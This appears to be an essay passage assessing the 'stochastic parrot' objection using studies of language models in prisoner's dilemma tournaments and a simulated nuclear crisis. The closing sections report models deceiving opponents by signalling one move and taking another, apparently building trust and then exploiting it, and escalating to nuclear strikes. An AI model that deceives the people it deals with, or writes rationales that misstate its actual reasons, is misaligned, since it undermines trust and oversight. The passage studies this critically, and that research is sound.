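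Bender's parrot objection is to language models and does not cover chess engines such as Deep Blue. Her article lists systems for "calculating good next moves" in chess or Go as a separate technology, along with programs that predict the shapes of proteins. She says that marketing lumps these technologies together to create the illusion of one flexible machine. This doesn't mean she thinks a chess engine understands chess, since the word "calculating" doesn't imply understanding.

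A common retort is that people are parrots too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender replied in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* (2024) that people do reuse one another's phrases, but because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. That answers Altman if the dispute is about intent, but it doesn't help to decide whether a model that defects has worked out that defecting is to its advantage.

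### Five claims under one name

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, observes that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique and became a general theory of what language models are. People who use the phrase now may be making any of at least five claims, which lead to different predictions about how a model will play board games.

| Claim | What it predicts about play | Could play refute it? |
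|---|---|---|
| The model has only word statistics | Failure when a good move depends on more than a few recent words | Yes |
| There is no reasoning inside | Moves that don't follow changes in the relevant facts | Yes, unless "reasoning" means one particular process |
| The skill is brittle | Collapse in games unlike those in the training text | Yes, by degrees |
| The words don't refer to anything | Nothing within a game | Hardly |
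| Nobody is accountable for the words | Nothing | No |

The claim about word statistics fits an older kind of program, the trigram model, which estimates the chance of a word by counting how often it follows the two words before it. If "they defected" occurs 200 times in its training text and "again" follows 120 times, the model gives "again" a probability of 0.6. Such a model could play Tit for Tat perfectly after reading enough transcripts, because Tit for Tat depends only on the opponent's last move. A player who looks only at the last round of the prisoner's dilemma meets just four situations, even though twenty rounds have about a trillion possible records of play, almost none of which can have appeared in any training text. Sensible play in a simple tournament is therefore weak evidence against even the crudest version of the objection. A move that depends on both the whole record and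 a number stated once at the top of the prompt would be better evidence.

If a model reasons about the game, its choice of move should depend in a definite way on the chance of the match ending. Suppose it knows that it faces Generous Tit for Tat and has just defected. Let *q* be the chance that the match continues after each round. If the model defects for ever, it expects 1.4 points a round, or a total of 1.4/(1 − *q*). If it cooperates now, it expects only 0.3 points this round, but the opponent will cooperate in the next, when the model can defect for 5. Alternating like this is worth (0.3 + 5*q*)/(1 − *q*²), which is more than constant defection whenever *q* is above about 0.31. (When matches are long, cooperating throughout is better still.) So the model should cooperate now if the chance of ending is below roughly 69 per cent, and defect if it is higher. A system that has only learned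 to associate short horizons with defection has no reason to switch near 69 per cent rather than near 50.

A model that passed many checks of this kind would be reasoning functionally. Some critics would still deny that it reasoned, because they reserve the word for a specific inner process, such as manipulating explicit symbols. The model's moves are only indirect evidence of whether it uses that process.

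Brittleness is in principle the easiest claim to test, but hardly anyone outside the companies that train the models knows what the training text contains. If a model does well at an unfamiliar game, a critic can always suppose that the text included something similar. To make a real prediction, the critic has to say beforehand which games are too different from the training text for the model to play well, and then accept the result.

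The parrot objection also makes a different kind of claim, about reference. In the WHYY interview, Bender distinguishes the conventional meaning of a word, which a community of speakers shares, from what a speaker intends by using it. She says that a language model has access only to "a shadow" of the conventional meaning, since words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. Feedback from the world doesn't obviously change this. Salvaggio considers a model that looks up whether a train has left. The model receives the answer as text and responds with more text, so in Salvaggio's view little has changed about meaning. A model playing in a tournament also receives the result of each round as text.

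If that is right, no series of moves could ever show that the model's words refer. A critic who says so protects the claim from counterevidence by giving up its predictions. Bender and Koller's argument still made predictions in 2020, when they treated the octopus's failure to help with the bear attack as evidence of what it lacked. A critic who counts failures as evidence that reference is missing should also count successes as some evidence that it is present. If the critic instead says the tasks never required reference, then the failures weren't evidence either.

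Accountability matters in strategy because players rely on promises and threats. When a person promises to cooperate and then defects, others can blame that person, and the prospect of blame helps make the promise credible. An opponent playing Grim Trigger can punish a language model for defecting, so a model can face consequences within a game. Bender is concerned with who answers for decisions outside the game. She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who identified four things that make responsibility for software hard to trace: the many people involved in it, licences that disclaim liability, the acceptance of bugs as normal, and the habit of blaming the computer. A general who follows a model's advice into a war is still responsible for the war, however well the model plays. This is a serious point about how people should use such systems, but as an argument about understanding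 it works only for those who think that being answerable for one's reasons is part of having them.

### The evidence from mathematics

The best evidence against the empirical claims comes from outside games. AI systems have now proved mathematical statements that people had long been unable to prove or refute.

None of these results can have been recalled from an existing proof, because none existed. Stitching together phrases that merely sound right would also rarely produce a long valid proof, because a proof fails if one essential step fails. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of following from what came before, a proof of 500 steps will be valid about once in 150 attempts. Someone could run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes a checker, but then the checker would account for some of the success. And a system whose steps follow 99 times in 100 is already sensitive to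 what follows from what, which is most of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics, so it is not stitching phrases together "haphazardly".

Many of the new proofs surely recombine known techniques, as a defender of the parrot objection may say, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians. The hard part is choosing the combination that works, and the frequency of phrases in old papers doesn't show which one that is. Brute search could explain some refutations without understanding, since a computer can sometimes try cases until it finds a counterexample. But it can't explain a proof that covers infinitely many cases, because no computer could try them all.

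So three general claims about systems built on language models are false: that they can only replay word statistics, that they can't reason functionally, and that they always break down beyond their training text. Each may still be true of a particular model in a particular game, since an opponent, unlike a mathematical problem, responds to what the player does. A system that can reason may also fail to do so on a given occasion. The proofs make it much less plausible that the Gemini model could only have been copying when it defected on the fourth move, but they don't show that it was doing anything else.

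The proofs leave the claim about reference almost untouched, because a proof's validity depends on its form. A program can check a proof line by line without any contact with numbers, if such contact is even possible, so the octopus might have been very good at mathematics. This is somewhat awkward for Bender and Koller, who treated arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret its words. A defender can either drop that example, on the grounds that numbers don't require contact, or accept that systems that began by learning form have somehow reached the world of arithmetic. Dropping the example concedes less and leaves the argument about bears intact.

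Accountability doesn't change either. If one of the proofs turns out to be wrong, mathematicians will expect the people who released it to explain the error, and the system will have no reputation to lose.

### Models trained to win

The 2021 passage described systems that had learned only to predict text. Most language models now go through further training, and Lin argues that calling them parrots confuses the first stage with the finished product. Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it alters the text predictor itself rather than adding a removable filter. Developers then place the model in a loop, where a program treats the model's output as an action and puts the result into the next prompt. Lin says this loop can work as a decision-making controller even though the model is still predicting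 the next token at each step.

A small calculation shows how much the training objective matters. Suppose that in the training text people cooperate 70 per cent of the time after a certain record of play. Training for prediction penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.7, so it learns to match the text. Suppose the model is then trained to earn points in single rounds against an opponent who cooperates half the time. If it defects with probability *d*, it earns 1.5 + 1.5*d* points on average, so training pushes *d* towards 1. The proportions in the text now determine only the probability of defecting that the model starts with.

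Defenders of the parrot objection have an answer when the reward comes from people. Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, describes chatbots as producing continuations that are both likely and likely to score well with human raters. Her encyclopedia article counts the raters among the hidden workers whose judgement companies present as the machine's intelligence. Salvaggio similarly locates the grounding in a person outside the model, who encourages some responses and discourages others. On this view, the understanding belongs to the people who train the model. That seems about right for a conciliatory tone or a polite refusal.

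The answer is much weaker when the reward comes from winning or from solving a problem. The rules of the prisoner's dilemma award the points, so no rater has to know which move is good. If the model finds a strategy that nobody described in its training text, it can't have borrowed that understanding from a person. People did write the rules and decide to reward points, but the same is true of a self-play chess program, which Bender puts in a different category. A language model trained heavily enough on winning would belong at least partly in that category, however it was first trained. Lin rejects the slogan but doesn't conclude that such a model is an agent with beliefs and desires, and recommends describing what it can reliably do.

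Defenders of the parrot objection can still argue that the model lacks reference and accountability, which a reward for points could not supply. For strategy in particular, they can also reply that a reward for winning depends on the move but reinforces the model's written reasons whenever the move succeeds, even if those reasons had nothing to do with its success. A model could therefore learn to calculate its moves while still explaining them by recombining what people usually say about such moves.

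## Language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

One match cannot show whether a model calculates its moves and only recites its reasons. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected far more evidence in seven tournaments, where language models made 31,949 moves and gave a rationale for each. They concluded that the models were reasoning, not just recalling the literature on the game, and that a model reached its decision by writing the rationale.

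Most of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Four of the ten programs were Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and the Bayesian program. Among the other six, Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. Gradual answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed, then cooperates twice. Prober opens by cooperating, defecting and cooperating, to test whether the opponent retaliates. Alternator and Random ignore the opponent's moves.

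An older pair of models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, played one tournament with a 10 per cent chance of the match ending after each round, then another at 25 per cent. A newer pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, played at 10, 25 and 75 per cent, and again at 10 per cent with a Random player put back in every phase. In the seventh tournament, also at 10 per cent, the newer pair met Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and Random. Every model received the same prompt, which contained the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the record of the match, along with instructions to maximise its total score and give its reasoning before its move.

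Each tournament had five phases. In each phase every player met every other, and then the more successful strategies multiplied. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated a strategy's new number of copies by dividing its average score per move by the average across strategies, squaring the result, multiplying it by the current number of copies, and rounding. A strategy with two copies therefore stayed at two if it scored between about 87 and 112 per cent of the average, apart from small corrections that held the total at 24. Surviving was not very hard, and when the newer models played at 25 per cent, no strategy, not even Random, gained or lost a copy in five phases.

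### When cooperation pays

Let *q* be the chance of another round. A player who always cooperates with Grim Trigger expects 3/(1 − *q*) points. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or when *q* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Tit for Tat forgives, so it is more tempting to exploit. A player can defect once for 2 extra points, then cooperate in the next round while Tit for Tat retaliates, getting 0 instead of 3. The average loss from retaliation is 3*q* points, so cooperating is better only if *q* is also at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. Generous Tit for Tat retaliates only nine times in ten, which reduces the loss to 2.7*q* and raises the threshold to 0.74. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is even easier to exploit. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating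 and defecting, so the defector's score alternates between 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as cooperation, but the 5 comes first, which is an advantage in a match that might end at any time.

| Opponent | How likely another round must be for steady cooperation to pay | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | 0.50 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Tit for Tat | 0.67 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
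| Generous Tit for Tat | 0.74 | Cooperate | Cooperate (just) | Defect |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Never pays | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Random, Alternator | Never pays | Defect | Defect | Defect |

These figures do not account for the tournaments' cap of 30 rounds, but fewer than one match in twenty would reach it even at a 10 per cent chance of ending. The three conditions had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, giving *q* values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. A good player that knew its opponent would therefore have no reason to play differently at 10 per cent than at 25 per cent, but at 75 per cent it should defect against every program in the table.

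### What the models did

| Tournament | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated | Gemini's rank | OpenAI's rank | Final copies (Gemini, OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 8th | 7th | 2, 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 9th | 7th | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 7th | 6th | 2, 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 4th | 8th | 2, 2 |
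| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 4th | 7th | 16, 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, Random put back | 84.4% | 87.3% | 7th | 8th | 3, 2 |
| Three companies' models, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | Not given | Not given | 6, 3 |

Twelve strategies were ranked by score per move. No language model ranked higher than fourth and most finished in the middle, so they survived more often than they won, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call them highly competitive. When the newer models played at 10 per cent, the Bayesian program ended with seven copies and the two language models had five between them.

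When each round had a 75 per cent chance of ending the match, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time, which was the better choice mathematically. It grew from 2 copies to 4, then 8, then 17. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. In one rationale it mentioned the 75 per cent chance but still cooperated because this "could foster trust" if the game went on.

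By the end, only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat were left. Both open by defecting, so nearly all the players were earning 1 point a round, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 3. These low scores don't count against Gemini's strategic competence, because its instructions were to maximise its own score.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and since matches end at random, a second run could easily produce different ranks and final populations. Chance can't explain Gemini's fall from 76.8 to 2.2 per cent over nearly 1,400 moves. But for most of those moves, Gemini was responding to the same prompt and mostly giving the same answer. With a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three moves in four, or roughly a thousand, were opening moves, for which the prompt always contains an empty record.

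The answer is also in textbooks, where "defect when the game is short" is one of the best-known rules about the prisoner's dilemma. A model that had learned this rule would not need to know the thresholds, because a 75 per cent chance of ending is far above all of them. Comparing a 25 per cent chance with a 40 per cent chance against Tit for Tat would have been more informative, because the best response changes at 33 per cent. Still, Gemini had to find the number in the prompt and apply the rule to it, which GPT-4o mini failed to do although it had presumably encountered the same rule. Gemini changed its decision when a relevant fact changed, so this is functional reasoning, though of a very limited kind.

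### New situations and distinct styles

Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons to think the models reasoned rather than just remembered: they faced situations that no training text could have covered, they played in different styles, and they adapted their rationales to the opponent.

The situations were new, so it is very unlikely that a model was replaying a match it had read. Nobody had published matches between these models, no player knew when a match would end, and Payne and Alloui-Cros report that three of the classic programs choose partly at random. A model could still have been following a remembered rule such as Tit for Tat, which can be applied to any record of moves.

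Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each player's style with a "strategic fingerprint" of four probabilities: how often the player cooperates after both players cooperated, after only the opponent defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. In the tournament with three companies' models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6 per cent of the time after only its opponent had defected, GPT-4o mini 47.3 per cent and Gemini 9.1 per cent. After only the model itself had defected, Claude cooperated 64.7 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 32.3 per cent and Gemini 15.9 per cent. All three were presumably trained on the same classics, so Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that they should have played alike if they were only retrieving that material.

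But even a very simple strategy can have a distinct fingerprint. Tit for Tat's is 1, 0, 1, 0 and Win-Stay Lose-Shift's is 1, 0, 0, 1, and a table with four entries could reproduce either. Later training could also explain the differences, if one company's raters rewarded an agreeable manner more than another's. The fingerprints are good evidence against the idea that every model copies one strategy from the literature, but they don't show whether a model reasons or just has a tendency to play a certain way.

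A fingerprint that changed sensibly with the chance of ending would be better evidence. As that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini's rate of cooperating after rounds in which only the opponent had defected fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 15.5 to 18.5 per cent. But Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that the models saw the record of the whole match and not just the last round, so a fingerprint averages over everything that came before and doesn't give the rule the model was following. A different mix of opponents could shift it even if the model's way of choosing stayed the same. Some of the figures also come from very few cases. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini's rate of 16.7 per cent came from one cooperation in six cases.

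### Whether the rationales drove the moves

Some of the rationales are impressive. Playing Alternator, Gemini listed the opponent's moves, identified the alternating pattern, predicted the next move correctly and defected. Its rationale also mentioned that the pattern had continued while it was defecting, which is why constant defection is right against Alternator. Yet it ended with a different argument, that defecting scores more whatever the opponent does. This is true of a single round against any opponent, so the same reasoning would also lead to defecting against Grim Trigger.

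In another match, with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini and its opponent had both cooperated for six rounds. Gemini correctly calculated that four rounds remained on average, guessed that the opponent always cooperated or was playing something like Tit for Tat, and cooperated. The opponent was playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift, against which constant defection would have been worth about 13.1 points and cooperation only 12. But Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger would also have cooperated for those six rounds, so Gemini could not tell which strategy it faced. Constant defection against either of those two would have been worth only 8 points. Cooperating was a sensible bet because it gave up about 1 point to avoid the risk of losing 4.

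Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a rationale like this is the decision process itself, made visible. A model generates the rationale and the move as one continuous text, so the earlier words shape what follows, and they call the rationale "the pathway, not the echo". They cite as support a mistake Gemini made when the match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini wrote in one rationale that the expected length was 4 rounds, not the correct 1.33, and it cooperated to build a relationship. Four rounds would have been right if 75 per cent had been the chance of continuing, so Gemini had apparently confused the two. Cooperating to build a relationship makes sense in a match expected to last 4 rounds but not in one expected to last 1.33, which suggests that the miscalculation led to the move.

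This is suggestive. Of the 146 coded rationales in which Gemini mentioned the horizon at 75 per cent, this rationale was the only one that ended in cooperation. But Payne and Alloui-Cros don't report how many of the other 145 made the same mistake and still ended in defection. If several did, the mistake would explain much less. The rationale is one of their best examples of reasoning, but it also contains some of the clearest recitation, praising Tit for Tat in the literature's standard terms as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving".

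They interpret a false memory in the same way. OpenAI's model wrote that both players had consistently cooperated, although the opponent had just defected, and then it cooperated. They argue that a model that chose its move from the real record and made up a reason afterwards would more likely have defected. But GPT-4o mini cooperated after 18.5 per cent of such defections in its tournament at 25 per cent, so cooperating there was not very unusual. The model could have been likely to cooperate from the start and then written a history that fitted that move.

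Payne and Alloui-Cros also rely on a correlation. At 10 and 25 per cent, both models cooperated less often when their rationales discussed the opponent, and OpenAI's model always cooperated when its rationales didn't. This is probably because many of the rationales that don't discuss the opponent come from opening moves, when there is no record to discuss and no defection to punish. In the sample at 10 per cent, 11 per cent of OpenAI's rationales didn't discuss the opponent, and about 10 per cent of moves in such matches are opening moves.

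The same explanation fits a result that the researchers call further evidence of strategic thinking. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, Gemini discussed the opponent in only 44 of 147 rationales, which they take as a sign that it realised opponents matter less in short matches. But about 75 per cent of its moves were opening moves, when there was no earlier play to discuss, and that is close to the 70 per cent of rationales that didn't discuss the opponent.

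One result is harder to explain away because it covers only moves made right after the opponent defected. OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 per cent of the time when the rationale discussed the opponent, and never in the about 23 cases when it didn't. Even so, a model that missed the defection could have both left the opponent out of its rationale and cooperated. Testing whether the rationale affects the move would require changing the rationale and seeing whether the move changes.

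All these figures depend on how two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, labelled a 10 per cent sample of the rationales. The two models applied different standards for opponent modelling. They agreed on 86.6 per cent of the opponent-modelling labels, but both gave the positive label so often that about 66 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the samples are also very small. Payne and Alloui-Cros contrast Gemini's near-constant attention to the horizon in the 75 per cent condition with a rate of 30 per cent for OpenAI's model. The 30 per cent is 3 rationales out of 10, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

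### Newer models and other methods

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem with fingerprints by asking five models directly what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times each. They described the game without naming it and called the moves L and R. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated except when only the other player had defected. GPT-4o played like Grim Trigger, cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting after anything else.

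Some traits of the companies' models persisted from the earlier tournaments. Claude still made amends after a successful defection, and Gemini still rarely did (1 time in 50). But Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after a round in which only the other player defected, whereas Claude 3 Haiku had done so more than half the time. The wording also affected how the models played. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", three of the five models defected almost constantly.

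The researchers then told the models that the chance of ending was 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both became less cooperative as this chance rose, though in different situations from each other. They are also the two reasoning models in the group, which fits the view that intermediate text helps a model to use the number. Claude and Meta's Llama 3.3 did not change their play in response to it. Yet Llama's strategy was in equilibrium at every value, meaning that no opponent could earn more against it than it earned against itself, while Gemini's and GPT-5's were not. Llama always played Grim Trigger, which remains an equilibrium until the chance of ending passes 50 per cent. A tournament score alone could not have revealed that Llama got the right result without responding to the chance of ending.

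In another experiment, the models played ten rounds and knew that the tenth was the last. Defecting in the last round is best whatever the other player does, but only GPT-5 did so. Pal and colleagues add that no model used backward induction, the argument that if both players will defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit, and so on back to the start. But GPT-5 was right not to use it against the other four models. With the usual payoffs, defecting only in round ten against a cooperative opponent earns 32 points, while starting in round nine earns 30 if the opponent retaliates.

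The closest thing to a replication is *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, which tested twelve newer models from four companies in five-phase evolutionary tournaments. Most kept cooperating even when matches were short, and only OpenAI's GPT-5-mini adapted well to match length. In 2025, Google's model adapted and OpenAI's did not, so this ability seems to depend more on the particular model than on the company.

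In games of exactly one round, by contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all the recent models they tested, including GPT-5.2, defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more, about half the time. The models may have learned "defect in a one-shot game" as a rule without learning what to do when another round is merely unlikely. This is a guess, because the instructions and models also differed between the studies.

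When the same models played repeatedly, changing the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made no difference. A good player would not have changed its play either, because with the payoffs in *CoopEval* (3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone) both thresholds are 0.5. The models made a clearer mistake when they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past moves. They cooperated more as future rounds became less likely, although that is a reason to cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues also found that, of four social dilemmas, the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and they suspect that the game may be too common in the training text.

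Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect play, because the thresholds are ratios and the multiplier cancels out. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) found that higher stakes moved models from defection towards cooperation. Presumably prompts with large numbers resemble different texts from prompts with small ones. The parrot objection predicts such influences, and the finding shows that they exist, but not that they determine most moves.

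Other experiments confirm that models differ from one another, but disagree about which company's models are more cooperative. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found marked differences across seven models in more than 200,000 decisions. They also found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when they had equal reason to expect the stranger to choose as they did. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues had researchers classify reasoning styles without knowing which model had produced the text, a better safeguard than using two of the companies' own models. They also found distinct styles, and longer reasoning did not reliably lead to better choices. But models from the same company can differ widely. In the baseline social dilemma, they estimated a reasoning depth of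 0.14 for OpenAI's o1 and 3.35 for its o3-mini.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, says his results support the fingerprints, with Gemini aggressive and OpenAI cooperative. He instructed models to write complete strategies that were aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and the strategies then competed in a simulated population. Aggression took over in up to 77 per cent of the runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in those runs eight of the twelve players were aggressive from the start, so 67 per cent would be expected from the starting mix alone. From an equal start, with the plainest prompt and no random errors, aggression took over in 2 per cent of runs for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The support is therefore weak, and he also cites an experiment with a different game in which OpenAI's model was the least cooperative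 of three.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against 240 classical strategies and report that the models matched or beat the best of them. The prompt named the game, which made it as easy as possible for the models to recall what they had learned about it in training. The paper contradicts itself about whether the models or its ten human participants adapted faster to a change of opponent, so that comparison is unreliable. Few of these experiments first check that a model has grasped the rules. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello did so with three older models in *Nicer than Humans* before studying how they played.

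### Predicting a partner without adapting

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested whether a model uses what it knows about the other player, which can be hard to tell from the prisoner's dilemma. They had several older models, including GPT-4, play games of ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 did well by being unforgiving. It began by cooperating, but after the other player defected once, it never cooperated again, even if that player cooperated in every later round. When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 would cooperate again after a defection.

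GPT-4 did poorly in a game in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option against a simple program that alternated between the two. It therefore scored only every other round, for a total of 50 points over ten rounds. Following the pattern would have earned 85.

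When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the pattern correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third if the prompt presented it as an onlooker. GPT-4 could predict what the other player would do but wasn't using its predictions to choose its own moves. When the researchers made it predict the program's move before choosing, it began to take turns from the fifth round and matched the program's choice in 80 per cent of rounds, up from 50. In games against 195 people, the version that predicted first also coordinated better, and its opponents more often took it for a human.

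This supports part of what Payne and Alloui-Cros believe about rationales, since making the model write a forecast clearly changed how it played. It also shows that a correct forecast proves little by itself, because GPT-4 could give one when asked and still play as if it did not know what the program would do next.

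## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In a study published in February 2026, Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in a simulated nuclear crisis. Like Akata and colleagues, he made the models write a forecast before each move. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay on the results, he writes that all three "understand that strategy is psychology" and that they cultivate reputations and then exploit them.

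Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in all, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. One player led Alpha, a state with 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other led Beta, which had only 347 but a much larger army. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from a ladder of thirty options. They could see a description of each option but not the number the program used for it.

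| Hidden number | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions |
| 20 | Limited sanctions |
| 60 | Artillery exchanges and limited air strikes |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of worse |
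| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Before each move, a model reflected on the situation, forecast the opponent's action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Whoever took the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points ended the game. Each action at 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the player who had the accident learned that the increase was accidental.

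These rules reward escalation, because the player who does less loses ground. That makes it less surprising that, in about 650 choices in Payne's study, no model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that backing down would set off a cascade of defections among allies, and in another that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

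News reports such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure covers every game in which either side ever reached 450, although the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. Payne's counts also seem to include actions that accidents had raised to a higher level. He lists only 28 actions at 450 or above in the whole tournament, excluding final turns.

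### With and without a deadline

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The models' records against one another differed sharply between the two conditions.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses (100%) | 2 wins, 4 losses (33%) |
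| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses (0%) | 6 wins, 2 losses (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses (25%) | 3 wins, 5 losses (38%) |

These numbers are small. If GPT-5.2's six losses had fallen at random among its twelve games, they would have included all four open-ended games about one time in 33. Claude's four losses all came under a deadline, which would also happen by chance about one time in 33. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories around them. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power, while some of the games with deadlines threatened the player with destruction. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in one of those threatening scenarios when the program did not enforce a deadline, which would help to separate the two effects, but he gives no figures.

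The clearest case is a contest over mineral rights, because its scenario mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. On the last turn GPT-5.2, which was behind Claude, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical nuclear strike, and won. This was a good move by the rules of the game, because no turns remained in which Claude could retaliate. It was functional reasoning, at least about how the game would end.

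GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games are harder to interpret. In one game, it wrote that it wanted to win back territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne assumes that a state wants security, with territory as a rough measure of it, but he notes that this is not explicit in the code. A player that would rather lose a border region than start a nuclear war may be pursuing its goal competently. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and after 40 turns the balance of territory had moved by half a point. Payne calls this mutual passivity, but most governments would consider it a very good outcome.

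### Signals and forecasts

Payne measures deception by comparing each model's signals with its actions. They matched 72 per cent of the time for Claude, 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Gemini. He also breaks down Claude's figures by level of escalation.

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | Harsher than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
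| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust while the stakes were low and abused it once they were high. But sorting turns by action tends to produce this pattern even without a plan. Suppose a player chose its signals and actions independently at random, each high one time in ten. Its signals would match 90 per cent of its low actions but only 10 per cent of its high ones, and the rest of its high actions would be harsher than signalled. Claude's signals were more informative than that, since they matched 40 per cent of its highest actions. A better test of whether Claude abused trust would be to sort the turns by signal and count how often a mild signal came with a harsh action.

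The timing of the signals is also a problem. According to the appendix that describes each turn, a player saw the opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the action, so a false signal couldn't hide the action it accompanied. Elsewhere Payne writes that players had to decide whether to trust a signal before seeing the action, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. If the appendix is right, a model that didn't know about the delay may still have been trying to deceive, but it could only have succeeded by misleading the opponent about later turns.

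Claude's best example of opponent modelling, which doesn't depend on signals, is its explanation of a sudden nuclear escalation. It wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint because of Claude's previous responses, and that the escalation "exploits that miscalculation". This meets even a strict standard, because Claude described a false belief, where the belief came from and how to exploit it. The explanation is weaker evidence that Claude had created the belief on purpose. To show that, Claude would have had to mention the plan during the earlier, quieter turns.

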